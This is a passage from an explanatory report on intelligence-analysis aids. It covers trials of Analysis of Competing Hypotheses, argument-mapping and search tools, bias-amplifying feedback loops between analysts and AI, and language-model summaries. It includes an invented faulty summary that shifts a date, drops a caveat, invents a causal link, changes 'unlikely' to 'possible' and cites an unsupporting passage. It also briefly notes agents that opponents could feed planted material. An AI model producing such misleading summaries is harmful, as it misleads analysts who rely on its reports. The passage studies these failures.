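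The tree also directs the search for evidence. For the canister to be missing, it must have been in the warehouse, it must no longer be there, and nobody may have checked it out. Mavis asks the warehouse supervisor, who confirms all three and adds that someone appears to have forced the lock. Security video then shows a person loading a container into a rented truck, and a guard's record gives its number plate. (The paper prints the plate as MDC-578 in one sentence and MDC-678 in another, the sort of discrepancy that entity matching has to deal with.)

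The analyst judges the relevance and believability of each item of evidence. TIACRITIS divides a witness's believability into competence, which covers access and understanding, and credibility, which covers truthfulness, objectivity and the ability to observe accurately. It then combines the judgments with simple rules. An item's force is the lower of its relevance and its believability. When several items favour a hypothesis, their joint force equals that of the strongest item. When a hypothesis requires several things to be true, the analyst can choose the lowest of their probabilities.

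The rules are easy to follow, but they differ from the rules of probability. If a hypothesis requires three independent conditions with chances of 85, 97 and 65 percent, the "lowest" rule gives 65 percent, whereas multiplying them gives 54 percent. The "lowest" rule errs towards overconfidence because the true figure cannot exceed the lowest value. Taking the strongest item errs towards underconfidence because a second independent witness adds nothing. However, this rule also makes the tree resistant to circular reporting, since a copied report adds nothing either.

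Tecuci and colleagues show how the program works on this one case but do not compare analysts who use it with those who do not.

### Trials of ACH

ACH is one of the few such methods that researchers have tested in experiments. Heuer's chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process", but the evidence for this was slight. Robert Folker, a US Air Force sergeant, compared ACH with less formal approaches in a paper published in January 2000. As Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) point out in *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, ACH helped analysts with only one of the two problems he used, though the Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking Intelligence Analysis* (2006) presents his result as a significant advantage for the method.

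Cheikes and colleagues then ran their own experiment, which the same four researchers published in a journal under the same title (Lehner, Adelman and colleagues, 2008). The 24 participants worked for a large research company, and half had experience as intelligence analysts. Investigators have never settled what caused the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, and all the participants considered three possible causes: a crewman had rammed the powder too hard, friction had caused a spark, or a gun captain had planted a device.

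Participants read 60 pieces of evidence in four rounds. The early rounds favoured ramming and sabotage, but the later ones contained more evidence against both. As a result, friction ended with the best balance of evidence for and against it, based on the researchers' ratings. After each round, participants divided 100 points among the possible causes. Half of them used an ACH matrix as they read.

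In the ACH group, average confidence in friction rose from 23 points to 32, while in the other group it fell from 30 to 29. The difference was not statistically significant, and both groups still favoured ramming at the end. The researchers also measured confirmation bias by checking whether people who favoured a cause gave more weight to later evidence for it. People in both groups did, with a correlation of 0.28 with ACH and 0.36 without, but the difference between the groups was again not significant. People rarely misread which way the evidence pointed. They mostly recognised when an item contradicted their view but gave it less weight.

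ACH appeared to help only the participants who had never worked as analysts. In that group, the correlation was 0.19 for those who used ACH and 0.77 for those who did not. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.30 with ACH and 0.18 without, which is not a significant difference. The result for beginners is based on seven people with ACH and five without, and the statistical test overstates its certainty because it treated nine measurements from each person as separate observations. Participants without ACH also rated the evidence at the end instead of as they read, so ACH was not the only difference between the two groups.

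In a larger experiment, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, examined the written work of 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training and had to use the method. All the analysts had to decide which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population (5, 20, 30 and 45 percent) and how common each of 12 characteristics was in each tribe. If the characteristics are independent, the most probable tribe under Bayes' rule is the Conda, with a probability of 46 percent.

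| | With ACH | Without ACH |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence best separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

The ACH group did more of what the method recommends but was no more accurate. Neither group did much better than guessing, which would have been right a quarter of the time. Analysts with ACH were much less likely to use the base rates, which are not mentioned in the method. Only 5 of the 25 followed the central instruction to count only inconsistent evidence. Most counted both consistent and inconsistent evidence, which is arguably better reasoning because it discards less information.

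The analysts also gave a probability for each tribe in a questionnaire, with results published in 2018. The four probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but on average they added up to 154 percent without ACH and 177 percent with it. The average error for each tribe was 21 percentage points without ACH and 26 with it, compared with 33 for random numbers. These differences between the groups could be due to chance, but any benefit from ACH is probably small, since its effect on the average error plausibly ranges from a 2-point reduction to an 11-point increase.

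Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which characteristics were informative, with a correlation of 0.68 between their ratings and a mathematical measure, against 0.17 in the other group. However, their probabilities were no more accurate. Two calculations made afterwards did improve accuracy, and a computer could do both without changing how anyone reasons. Adjusting each analyst's four probabilities by the smallest amount that made them add up to 100 percent reduced the average error by 35 percent. Averaging the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts brought the reduction to 61 percent.

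Dhami and colleagues argue that if ACH does not help with such a tidy problem, there is little reason to expect it to help with a messy one. That does not quite follow, because the task listed all four hypotheses and so could not show whether ACH helps analysts think of an explanation they would have missed. The task also gave the analysts no reason to favour one hypothesis at the start, and a method for reducing confirmation bias can help less when people have no belief to confirm.

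Other experiments did test the effect of early impressions. In 2019, Whitesmith reported an experiment with 46 people, seven of them from British intelligence and the rest staff and students at King's College London. ACH reduced neither confirmation bias nor the effect of the order in which evidence arrived. In *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making* (2021), participants considered a criminal case. With or without ACH, they preferred questions that might clear the suspect, so the method had no bias towards guilt to remove. Those using ACH also failed to apply it properly. Together, these trials give no good reason to expect ACH to make an experienced analyst more accurate, though most were too small to rule out a modest benefit.

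### Making reasoning open to review

Defenders of ACH reply that it also documents analysts' reasoning. Heuer recommends it for controversial issues on which analysts want to leave an "audit trail" of what they considered and how they reached their judgment. A supervisor who disagrees with the cargo-ship matrix can question the −2 for the arms broker. With an ordinary essay, the supervisor might not notice that the conclusion depends on the broker. Heuer also suggested that a matrix makes disagreement between colleagues less personal.

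The British experiment casts doubt on this argument, because an audit trail is useful only if it records the reasoning that led to the conclusion. Only one of the 25 analysts with ACH applied the rating scale consistently, and nine reached a final conclusion that did not match their own matrix. All 16 analysts without ACH whose work allowed a comparison reached the conclusion that their notes supported.

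Yet the researchers could find those nine mismatches because they had the matrices to check. A reviewer could do the same and send the report back, and a program could also compare the conclusion with the matrix. The trials scored the analysts' own judgments and did not test whether a reviewer catches more errors with a matrix than with an essay, so they do not settle the defenders' argument.

*Resolving Goal Conflicts via Argumentation-Based* analysis introduces Arg-ACH, which combines the matrix with explicit arguments to record more of the reasoning. According to Dhami and colleagues, in a comparison of the two methods with 20 students, those who used Arg-ACH stated their assumptions more explicitly and reasoned in a way that others could repeat more easily. Dhami and colleagues note that it is unclear how this would reduce confirmation bias or make judgments more accurate.

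### CREATE and REASON

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, has supported two programmes on these problems. One, CREATE (Crowdsourcing Evidence, Argumentation, Thinking and Evaluation), paid four university teams to build systems in which groups reason together online. Tecuci's group at George Mason University let a crowd contribute to its evidence trees. A team led by Monash University in Australia built BARD, in which small groups draw a network of causes and evidence and estimate the probabilities, and the computer then applies Bayes' rule.

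BARD's designers published an experiment in 2020 in which groups using the system wrote better-reasoned answers to test problems than people working alone without it. This result is more encouraging than any from the ACH trials. But the experiment did not separate the effect of the software from the effect of working in a group. Some of BARD's advantage may have come from the group, since simply averaging the 50 British analysts' judgments improved them considerably.

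The later programme, REASON (Rapid Explanation, Analysis and Sourcing Online), is about software that comments on an analyst's draft. The software is meant to point out relevant evidence the analyst has not used and weaknesses in the argument, leaving the analyst to decide what to change. Because the analyst writes first, the draft cannot start from the machine's conclusion. Testing whether the comments help would require comparing reports revised with them to reports revised for the same length of time without them.

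### Language models and shared arguments

Older argument software required people to enter every claim and link by hand, but language models can now extract them from documents. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system in which a person and a language model work on the same diagram of an argument. The diagram uses six roles defined by the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. In the case of the ship, the claim might be that it carries missile parts, and the grounds that an arms broker paid the freight. The warrant is the assumption connecting the two, that arms brokers seldom pay to ship anything else, and the backing is the evidence for that assumption. A qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim, and a rebuttal might be that the broker also owns a farm supply company.

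GroundWork keeps two versions of the argument: a fixed one containing what the model extracted from the documents, and the analyst's working version. The model can propose changes to the working version, but they take effect only if the analyst accepts them. To compare claims, the system builds an ACH-style matrix, with the evidence that best distinguishes between the claims at the top. The analyst can overrule the model's ratings or set a piece of evidence aside to see how the comparison changes without it.

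In a worked example, an analyst asks whether the United States can close its gap in the supply of rare-earth magnets within five years. The analyst enters "can" and "cannot" as rival claims and compares them using five public reports. Most of the evidence, such as dependence on China, fits both claims. A summary of the same reports might have listed these problems as support for "cannot", although they are current conditions and give little indication of how fast new factories could open.

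Two other examples show why counting items can mislead. A researcher examining a redesigned cancer drug finds 16 items that support a benefit for patients and four that oppose it, but 12 of the 16 come from four studies in mice. When a lawyer sets aside one inspector general's report, half of the support for a causal claim disappears. In both cases, the links to the documents show that a long list of items came from few sources. The links would not show that two documents had the same informant unless the documents gave some sign of it.

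The system's designers wrote these examples themselves. They also used their own networks to recruit four professionals, who worked in consultancy, product development, law and immunology. None was an intelligence analyst. Each watched a guided demonstration of GroundWork during a video call of about an hour and discussed how the system related to their work. The study did not compare GroundWork with a chatbot, a paper matrix or unaided work, and it did not measure whether anyone reached a more accurate conclusion.

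The interviews suggest ways such a system may fall short. All four interviewees recognised the parts of an argument, but they judged the weight of evidence by things the diagram does not capture. The lawyer wanted to know which court had decided a case and how recently, and the immunologist wanted to know whether a paper had passed peer review. The consultant worried about losing control, because sorting the documents was also a way of learning what they said. An analyst who accepts a finished diagram may likewise know the material less well than one who built it.

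*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) describes a framework for reducing the risk that people and AI systems settle on an explanation too early. A language model proposes several combinations of causes, and none becomes the official conclusion until its score passes a threshold. Decision makers set a higher threshold where acting on a wrong answer would be far worse than continuing to investigate. Until an explanation passes, they see the competing explanations, how plausible each one is, and the evidence that would decide between them. This could be useful when an opponent plants evidence to prompt a quick, wrong conclusion.

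Pareschi demonstrates the idea on an epidemic and a cyberattack but does not test whether it helps people make better decisions. The scores depend partly on a language model's measure of how similar a cause and an observation are in meaning. This similarity is not a likelihood ratio, because "the ship carries missile parts" and "the ship carries no missile parts" are similar sentences with opposite implications. Pareschi suggests that a model trained to recognise contradictions could be used instead. The framework also assumes that its list of possible causes includes the right ones, and the car mechanics in Heuer's example show how easily even experts overlook what a list leaves out.

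## Search and ranking tools that decide what the analyst sees

An evidence matrix or an argument diagram can contain only what someone has read. When a collection holds 100,000 reports, nobody reads all of them, so a search tool's ranking largely determines which ones the analyst opens. Many tools in turn adjust their ranking based on what users open, mark or move around the screen.

### Relevance scores and cut-offs

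A search tool scores each document's relevance to a query. The simplest tools count the words that the document shares with the query and give more weight to rare ones, so "Halden Star" counts for more than "ship". Others use a language model to convert the query and the documents into lists of numbers and compare those, so a search for "freighter" can find a report about a "cargo vessel". With a classifier, an analyst marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program uses their wording to estimate how likely each remaining document is to be relevant.

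A cut-off then turns the scores into a reading list. The cut-off may be a number in the tool's settings or the point where the analyst stops reading, such as the end of the second page of results. Precision is the share of documents on the list that are relevant. Recall is the share of relevant documents in the collection that are on the list.

Suppose that 50 of 100,000 reports bear on whether a ship carries missile parts, and that a tool lists 90 percent of the relevant reports and 1 percent of the others. The analyst gets 45 relevant reports and about 1,000 irrelevant ones. Recall is 90 percent, but precision is about 4 percent, or one relevant report in every 23 listed. Precision is low because only one report in 2,000 is relevant, not because the tool is bad. The tool is 90 times as likely to list a relevant report as an irrelevant one, and that likelihood ratio is ten times that of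 the informant's report in the earlier example.

Raising the cut-off shortens the list. The figures for the two higher cut-offs below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Cut-off | Relevant reports listed | Irrelevant reports listed | Precision | Relevant reports missed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | 45 | 1,000 | 4% | 5 |
| Medium | 30 | 100 | 23% | 20 |
| High | 15 | 10 | 60% | 35 |

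At a minute per report, the longest list takes more than 17 hours to read and the shortest takes 25 minutes. The shortest list omits 35 of the 50 relevant reports, yet it makes the best impression because most of what it contains is useful. Because analysts see every false alarm but none of the misses, their complaints tend to push the cut-off up.

### Estimating what the search has missed

Lawyers face the same problem when they search a company's files for evidence. Yang, Lewis and Frieder (2021), in *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review*, compare ways of deciding when such a search has found enough. The most reliable is to read a random sample of the collection and check what share of the relevant documents in the sample the search has found. This share estimates the search's recall. Estimating recall to within 5 percentage points, with 95 percent confidence, takes a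 sample containing about 385 relevant documents. If 1 percent of the collection is relevant, someone would have to read about 38,500 documents. In the ship example, a sample like this is impossible because the whole collection contains only 50 relevant documents.

A method that takes less work estimates the total number of relevant documents from a small sample and stops the search when it has found that many. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) calls this "countdown" rule seriously flawed, partly because it ignores chance variation in the sample. A random sample of 2,000 of the 100,000 reports would contain one relevant report on average, which gives the correct estimate of 50. But there is a 36 percent chance that the sample contains none, in which case the estimate would be zero and the search would not start. There is also a 26 percent chance that it contains two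 or more. The estimate would then be at least 100, and the analyst would read the whole collection without finding that many.

Yang and colleagues instead use the classifier's own scores. If pᵢ is the estimated probability that document i is relevant, then

estimated recall = (sum of pᵢ over the documents read) / (sum of pᵢ over all documents)

If the probabilities of relevance add up to 40 for the documents read and 10 for the rest, estimated recall is 80 percent. In tests, rules based on this estimate came close to a range of recall targets and saved much of the reading. The method assumes that the probabilities are well calibrated, which is rarely exactly true. The estimate can also mislead if the analyst's own choices have taught the classifier to give reports about farm machinery a probability near zero. Those reports then add almost nothing to the total for unread documents, so estimated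 recall stays high even though the search has missed them all.

### How choices change the next list

Legal reviewers usually train the classifier while they review documents. The program selects a batch of a few hundred documents, a person marks each as relevant or not, and the program retrains the classifier on those marks, then uses it to select the next batch. Active learning is the name for methods in which the program chooses the examples that a person labels. One common method picks the documents about which the classifier is least certain, because their labels improve it the most. Relevance feedback picks the documents with the highest scores. It finds relevant documents quickly but seldom selects any that are unlike those the person has already marked relevant.

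Analysts often give no explicit labels, so the tool infers their interests from what they open, bookmark or rearrange. ForceSPIRE displays documents as points on a map and adjusts its model when the analyst moves them. If the analyst drags two reports about an arms broker together, the program can give more weight to the terms they share and rearrange the map. In *Warning, Bias May Occur*, Wall, Blaha and colleagues (2017) note that such systems spare users the complexity of the underlying model, but warn that they may "simply echo the users' biases back to them". An analyst may think of moving the reports as tidying up and not realize that it changes the ranking.

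The inference can also be wrong. *A Unified Comparison of User Modeling Techniques for Predicting Data Interaction* (Ha, Monadjemi and colleagues, 2022) tested how well programs could predict which item a person would select next. When participants looked for particular crimes on a map of 1,951 incidents, the best programs put the next choice among their top 100 guesses more than 90 percent of the time. In another study, participants searched 3,000 short messages for signs of an epidemic, and every program did so less than half the time. The message search is closer to intelligence work, in which people search text without knowing exactly what they will find.

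Even correct inferences can narrow a search. Suppose half the useful reports about the ship concern an arms broker and half concern an importer of farm machinery, and the tool shows 20 reports at a time. The analyst has a slight hunch about the broker and opens 60 percent of the broker reports but 40 percent of the importer reports. The tool then divides the next list in proportion to what the analyst opened.

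| List | Reports about the broker | Reports about the importer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First | 10 | 10 |
| Second | 12 | 8 |
| Third | 14 | 6 |
| Fourth | 15 | 5 |
| Fifth | 17 | 3 |
| Sixth | 18 | 2 |

The hunch never grows stronger in this example, but the ratio of broker reports to importer reports rises by half with each list because the tool counts the same preference again. Circular reporting counts the same informant more than once in much the same way. An analyst who sees only the sixth list could reasonably conclude that the collection is mostly about the broker. Designers build tools this way because the narrowing saves hours of reading if the broker is the key to the case, but the lists would look the same if the hunch were wrong.

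Analysts often form a hunch before they use any tool. Kang and Stasko (2014), in *Characterizing the intelligence analysis process through a longitudinal field study*, followed three teams of student analysts through ten-week projects for real clients. Each team began by mapping the issues it thought the question involved, then divided the topics among its members. They searched for keywords, set up news feeds from chosen websites and put useful sources into a shared library. Their instructor said that analysts usually keep such a map in their heads, and that it influences their judgments far more than the data do. A team that leaves a topic off its map will probably not search for it or subscribe to feeds about it, so even a perfect ranking algorithm would have no documents on that topic to rank.

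The loop can also affect what new information is collected. *The Butterfly Effect in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2023) gives the example of predictive policing, in which software sends officers to areas with many recorded crimes, where they record more crimes. Similarly, an intelligence agency that points its satellites at the port it has the most reports about will soon have even more reports about that port.

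Some newer systems can also run the search loop without an analyst. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (Palmieri, Ghanem and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that run a search, examine the results and use them to choose the next search. An early mistake could therefore affect a series of searches before a person sees any results. The 74 studies it reviews tested such agents only under benign conditions, but an opponent may publish material specifically so that a search will find it.

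### Experiments on people and AI amplifying each other's bias

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) tested whether bias grows as it passes from people to a machine and back. They showed 50 people sets of 12 faces, each set for half a second, and asked whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the sets were more sad, but participants chose "more sad" 53 percent of the time. The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it chose "more sad" 65 percent of the time.

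A new group of participants gave their own answer to each set, saw the network's answer, and could then change theirs. Before they saw any of the network's answers, they had chosen "more sad" 50 percent of the time. By the last block of trials, 61 percent of their initial answers were "more sad." When participants saw other people's answers instead, the share did not change significantly. Part of the effect came from what participants believed about the source, because human answers labeled "AI" also shifted their judgments, to 55 percent.

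The network exaggerated the bias because its training labels were inconsistent. When the researchers trained it on accurate labels with a bias of 3 percentage points, its answers had the same bias. When they trained it on random labels with that bias, it answered "more sad" every time. If the pictures don't help predict the labels, the network makes the fewest errors by always giving the more common answer. Clicks are noisy labels too, because an analyst may open a report for its title or its place on the list. A search tool that learns from clicks could therefore turn a slight preference into a strong one.

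In another experiment, 120 people estimated what share of moving dots were going right. Those who worked with an algorithm whose estimates were too high began to give higher estimates themselves, even though they gave each one before seeing the algorithm's. With an accurate algorithm, participants' average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. The two algorithms had equally strong effects, but participants thought the accurate one had influenced them more.

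In the experiment with faces, the researchers did not retrain the network on the second group's answers, so the results do not show whether the bias would keep growing or level off. Participants also judged the faces in half a second, with no time to check anything, whereas an analyst can reread a report. Still, the experiments show that a biased tool can change what people think as well as what they see.

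*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar effect when people already had a bias. Participants chose character traits to match photographs of strangers, first alone and then with recommendations they believed came from an AI. When the recommendations followed gender stereotypes, participants' choices became more stereotyped.

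A bias acquired from AI can also persist after people stop using it. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) had participants classify fictional tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. The AI's advice was always wrong for one type of sample and right for the rest. In the second of three experiments, with 198 people, half received a general warning that AI can be biased and make mistakes. After the researchers switched the AI off, unwarned participants still misclassified 24 to 31 percent of the samples of the type the AI had got wrong, compared with 13 to 14 percent for warned participants. In the third experiment, however, warned participants who had used the AI made more errors than people who had worked without it.

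Bias can spread without a model being retrained, but it does not always grow. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) studies groups of language models that receive recommendations based on the group's earlier choices. The models stay fixed, so freezing a search tool's model would not break the feedback loop between clicks and rankings if the rankings still depended on past clicks. The paper also cites an experiment on rewriting stories in which AI-only groups lost diversity, while mixed groups of people and AI balanced creativity and diversity better. Another experiment, on the spread of opinions, gave preliminary evidence that mixed groups end up less polarised. A colleague who searches independently may therefore help counteract the loop, as long as the tool does not base both people's rankings on the same clicks.

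### Measuring an analyst's bias from interaction logs

If a tool records what an analyst opens, it could also warn the analyst that the search is becoming one-sided. Wall, Blaha and colleagues proposed six measures for this. Three measure how much of the available material the analyst has interacted with (coverage), and three measure how evenly the analyst's attention is spread (distribution). They linked these measures to biases that Heuer described. For instance, someone who keeps returning to reports that support a disproved hypothesis may still be influenced by discredited evidence.

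Their measure of attention to a particular attribute compares what the analyst opened with what an indifferent reader would have opened. Suppose a quarter of the reports in a file mention the arms broker. Among 40 reports opened at random, about 10 would mention the broker and 30 would not. If the analyst opened 20 of each, the standard chi-square statistic is

χ² = (20 − 10)²/10 + (20 − 30)²/30 ≈ 13.3

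A gap this large would occur by chance about 3 times in 10,000. The bias score is 1 minus that probability, or 0.9997 on a scale from 0 to 1.

One drawback is that the score depends on the length of the session as well as the strength of the preference. In a larger file with the same mix, an analyst who opened 1,000 reports, 300 of them about the broker, would get the same score of 0.9997, although 30 percent is hardly different from the expected 25. Adaptive Contextualization, a method that Ha and colleagues also tested, avoids this problem by using the Hellinger distance between two sets of shares, p in the file and q among the reports opened:

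H = √(½ Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

This gives 0.18 for the analyst when half of the reports they opened were broker reports, and 0.04 for the one when 30 percent were. *Selection Bias Tracking and Detailed Subset Comparison for High-Dimensional Data* (2019) builds on the same method to track whether an analyst's filters have left an unrepresentative part of the data.

Neither measure can show whether the preference is a mistake. An analyst assigned to investigate the broker should open far more reports about the broker than a random reader would. Wall and her co-authors stress that bias in their sense is not always bad, and they suggest that better models of unbiased behaviour could replace the random reader. But building such a model for an open question requires knowing in advance which reports deserve attention.

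Early trials were promising when researchers knew what bias to expect. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (2025) describes a test in which measures from Wall and her co-authors gave encouraging results on a task designed to make participants anchor on certain information. VALCRI, a European project on criminal intelligence, aimed to prevent or reduce biases among police analysts. In *Discovering Cognitive Biases in a Visual Analytics Environment*, Bedek, Nussbaumer and colleagues (2017) outline three ways to measure these biases, based on theory, observed behaviour and data.

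Ha and colleagues compared five bias detectors and found a serious weakness. All five correctly identified the focus of people told to look for crimes of one type or in one area, but only two did so when the task combined type and area. The team then tested the detectors on records of 12 people choosing members of a political committee. Two researchers had examined each person's choices and found no sign of bias, but every detector reported some, often with high certainty. Some of the detectors assume that the user is always biased, and one that allows for an unbiased user treats this as one of many possible patterns.

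In *Left, Right, and Gender*, Wall, Narechania and colleagues (2021) argue that false alarms about bias do little harm beyond a bruised ego, whereas a missed bias may lead to errors that nobody corrects. Ha and colleagues reply that false alarms can erode trust. Their argument is stronger, because a warning that appears as often in unbiased sessions as in biased ones has a likelihood ratio of 1 and so gives the analyst no evidence about whether a session is biased.

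Wall and Narechania's team also tested whether people make more balanced choices when they can see their own patterns of attention. About 50 participants chose a committee of ten from 180 fictional politicians to review public opinion on an abortion law. Some saw the politicians they had examined change colour, some saw a summary comparing their attention with the whole list before they finalised their choices, and some saw both. People who saw the summary at that stage revised their committees more often. But the final committees were no closer to the list's mix of parties and genders, and tended to be slightly further from it on party. The researchers speculate that the display made people more aware of preferences they already held and wanted to act on. One participant, for example, deliberately chose mostly women, believing that the issue was for women to comment on. *Competing Models*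 (2020) likewise notes that showing people their bias may lead them to explore more widely or to confirm that their focus was deliberate.

### Searching the discarded pile

A more direct remedy is to look at what the tool left out. At the high cut-off in the earlier example, the discarded pile holds 99,975 reports, 35 of them relevant. Legal reviewers once commonly sampled 2,399 documents, which Yang and colleagues trace to the sample size needed to estimate the share of relevant documents in a discarded pile to within 2 percentage points. Here, that margin is about 2,000 reports, far too wide when only 35 are relevant. A random sample of 2,399 has a 57 percent chance of containing at least one of the 35. If it contains none, the analyst can say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about 125 relevant reports are missing.

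Reading just below the cut-off turns up far more relevant reports than reading a random sample. Moving from the high cut-off to the medium one adds 105 reports, of which 15 are relevant, while 105 random reports from the pile would probably contain none. But the tool already ranks the reports just below the cut-off fairly high. If it has learned to rank everything about the importer near the bottom, only a random sample or a new search is likely to bring those reports back. Even one can be valuable, because the analyst can use it to start a search on a subject that the ranking had hidden.

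Another check is whether the search finds documents already known to be relevant. Yang and colleagues describe a method in which reviewers draw random documents until they have ten relevant ones, hide these from the search and stop only when the search has found all ten. For the ship, this would mean reading about 20,000 reports first. It would take less work for a colleague to choose a few known reports supporting each explanation and check where the tool ranks them. Because these reports would not be a random sample, they could not be used to estimate recall, but they would show whether one explanation had dropped out of the results.

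Designers can also limit the loop itself. If the tool in the earlier example reserved 4 of its 20 places for reports split equally between the broker and the importer, the number of broker reports would level off at about 15. Without this rule, it reaches 18 by the sixth list and keeps rising. However, when the hunch is right, some of the reserved places go to less useful reports.

Analysts can apply Heuer's advice by searching for evidence against the explanation they favour. This works best as a separate search with its own history, so that clicks on reports about the broker do not affect the ranking of reports about the importer. An analyst might ask what documents, such as an import licence or a dealer's order, would exist if the cargo were farm machinery, and search for those.

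The experiments by Allan and colleagues suggest that contrary material can change people's minds. When the recommendations went against gender stereotypes, participants' original bias disappeared or reversed, although these recommendations influenced them less than the ones that agreed with the stereotypes. They had more effect when a language model wrote a description around the recommended traits than when the traits appeared without explanation. However, participants were forming first impressions and had no case to defend. An analyst who already suspects the broker may find the importer's order and still discount it, as participants in the USS Iowa experiment discounted contrary evidence.

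## Language models that summarise sources and draft reports

Once an analyst has found the relevant reports, a language model can do much of the remaining reading and writing. It can condense a stack of documents into a page of prose with a citation after each sentence. The page may also contain hallucinations, which are statements that the model presents as fact but the documents do not support. These are hard to spot because they read as smoothly as the rest of the page.

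### From documents to draft

A language model writes by estimating how probable each possible next word is, given all the text so far. It chooses one, adds it to the text and repeats. Without documents, it relies on patterns learned from its training data, which cannot include last night's intercepts. Many tools therefore use retrieval-augmented generation. A search program finds passages that match the question, and the software puts them in the model's input with the question and instructions. The model then condenses the passages into a draft and marks which passage each sentence comes from.

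In *New sources of inaccuracy?*, Shao (2025) notes that giving a language model retrieved passages can improve its accuracy but does not eliminate hallucinations, because the model still works by predicting the next word. The passages only make sentences they support more probable.

Errors can enter at every stage. If the search misses a report, nothing in the draft shows that it is absent. The software may split long documents, so that a claim reaches the model without the warning about its source that came two paragraphs later. When the model condenses the text, it may drop caveats, which take up space without adding events. When it joins facts into prose, it may add a "because" or an "after" that appears in no source. In many tools, the model predicts citations the same way it predicts any other word. A program can easily check that a cited passage exists, but checking that it supports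 the sentence requires understanding both.

### A report and its faulty summary

Here is an invented report about the cargo ship from the earlier examples, with its passages lettered:

> (A) On 4 March, a port worker reported that dockers had loaded about 40 crates onto the Halden Star. He did not see inside them. (B) A colleague had told him that the crates might contain missile parts. (C) Freight records show that Rashidi, a broker, paid for the voyage. (D) In January, Rashidi met an official from a foreign missile programme. We do not know why. (E) This office considers it unlikely that the ship is carrying missile parts.

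A model might summarise it like this:

> On 4 March, dockers loaded crates of missile parts onto the Halden Star, according to a port worker (A). Rashidi, a broker, arranged the voyage with a missile official in January and later paid for it (C, D). The reporting office considers it possible that the ship is carrying missile parts (E).

| Words in the summary | What the report supports | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
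| "On 4 March, dockers loaded" | The worker reported on 4 March, but the loading may have been earlier | Shifted date |
| "crates of missile parts" | The worker did not see inside and was repeating a colleague's guess | Dropped caveat |
| "(A)" | Missile parts come up in passage B, not in A | Citation that does not support its sentence |
| "after arranging it with a missile official" | There was a payment and there was a meeting, with no known connection | Invented link between two true facts |
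| "possible" | "Unlikely" | Changed probability word |

Directive 203 defines "unlikely" as a 20 to 45 percent chance. It does not define "possible", which a reader could take to mean almost any probability.

Suppose there was a second report, in which customs officers opened ten of the crates and found tractor parts. This report used the ship's former name, so the search did not retrieve it. An analyst could check every sentence of the summary against its cited passage and still not notice that the second report was missing.

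The dropped caveat alone could change the conclusion. If the starting probability is 1 percent, a dockside rumour of missile parts with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises it to about 2 percent. An analyst who mistakes the rumour for an eyewitness report, with a ratio of 9, will raise it to about 8 percent.

### Tests of summaries and citations

A summary is faithful to the extent that the source supports its claims. A common way to measure this is to split the summary into single claims and check each one. *CHI* (2026), a paper on scoring summaries, describes how the FActScore method does this for biographies, using Wikipedia as the reference. One limitation, according to the paper, is that such methods give only one overall score, so a summary with three wrong names scores the same as one with three wrong numbers. The score would also not distinguish misspelling a port's name from changing "unlikely"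 to "possible".

According to *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026), checking programs can detect coarse errors, such as a swapped name or a missing "not", but are much less reliable at detecting changed quantities, reversed causes and events in the wrong order. These subtler errors are common in claims that require reasoning or synthesis, which make up much of all-source analysis. The Halden Star summary would pass a check of names and dates, since all of them are in the report.

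Real summaries contain similar errors. In one example from *Averaging Bias* (2026), a summary says a football team won consecutive matches against Arsenal and West Brom, but the source supports only the win over West Brom. In another, a summary says a company provides cloud services and cites a passage that never refers to the company. A reader who glanced at either source would find the right topic and might look no further.

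In *Faithful by Design* (2026), raters scored three models' summaries of clinical trials on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 for a clear violation to 3 for full faithfulness. The models did fairly well at conveying statistics, averaging 2.73, but averaged only 1.55 for avoiding unsupported claims. If the raters used whole numbers, at least 45 percent of the scores for unsupported claims must have been 1. The study was small, with 51 annotated pairs, and the models (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) were no longer among the strongest by late 2026. But the pattern suggests that drafts need to be checked for unsupported claims as well as wrong figures.

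Results also depend on the task. Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics, reports that the European Broadcasting Union found that AI assistants misrepresented news content in 45 percent of the cases it evaluated. Palmieri and colleagues found only one system for open-source intelligence whose designers had measured hallucination from start to finish. Its hallucination rate was 4 percent, under favourable conditions that others could not reproduce. More than twenty of the studies they reviewed listed hallucination as a concern.

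Even a low error rate per sentence adds up over a report. If each sentence has a 97 percent chance of being faithful, and errors are independent, a draft of 30 sentences has only a 40 percent chance of containing no error:

0.97³⁰ ≈ 0.40

Lawyers have had the most public trouble with false citations. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving AI-fabricated citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. An error rate can't be calculated from this count, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers wrote with AI. An intelligence tool could easily prevent many of these errors by rejecting any citation that does not match a document in its store. Citations to real documents that do not support the claim are much harder to catch.

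### What a hallucination rate of 4 or 59 percent means

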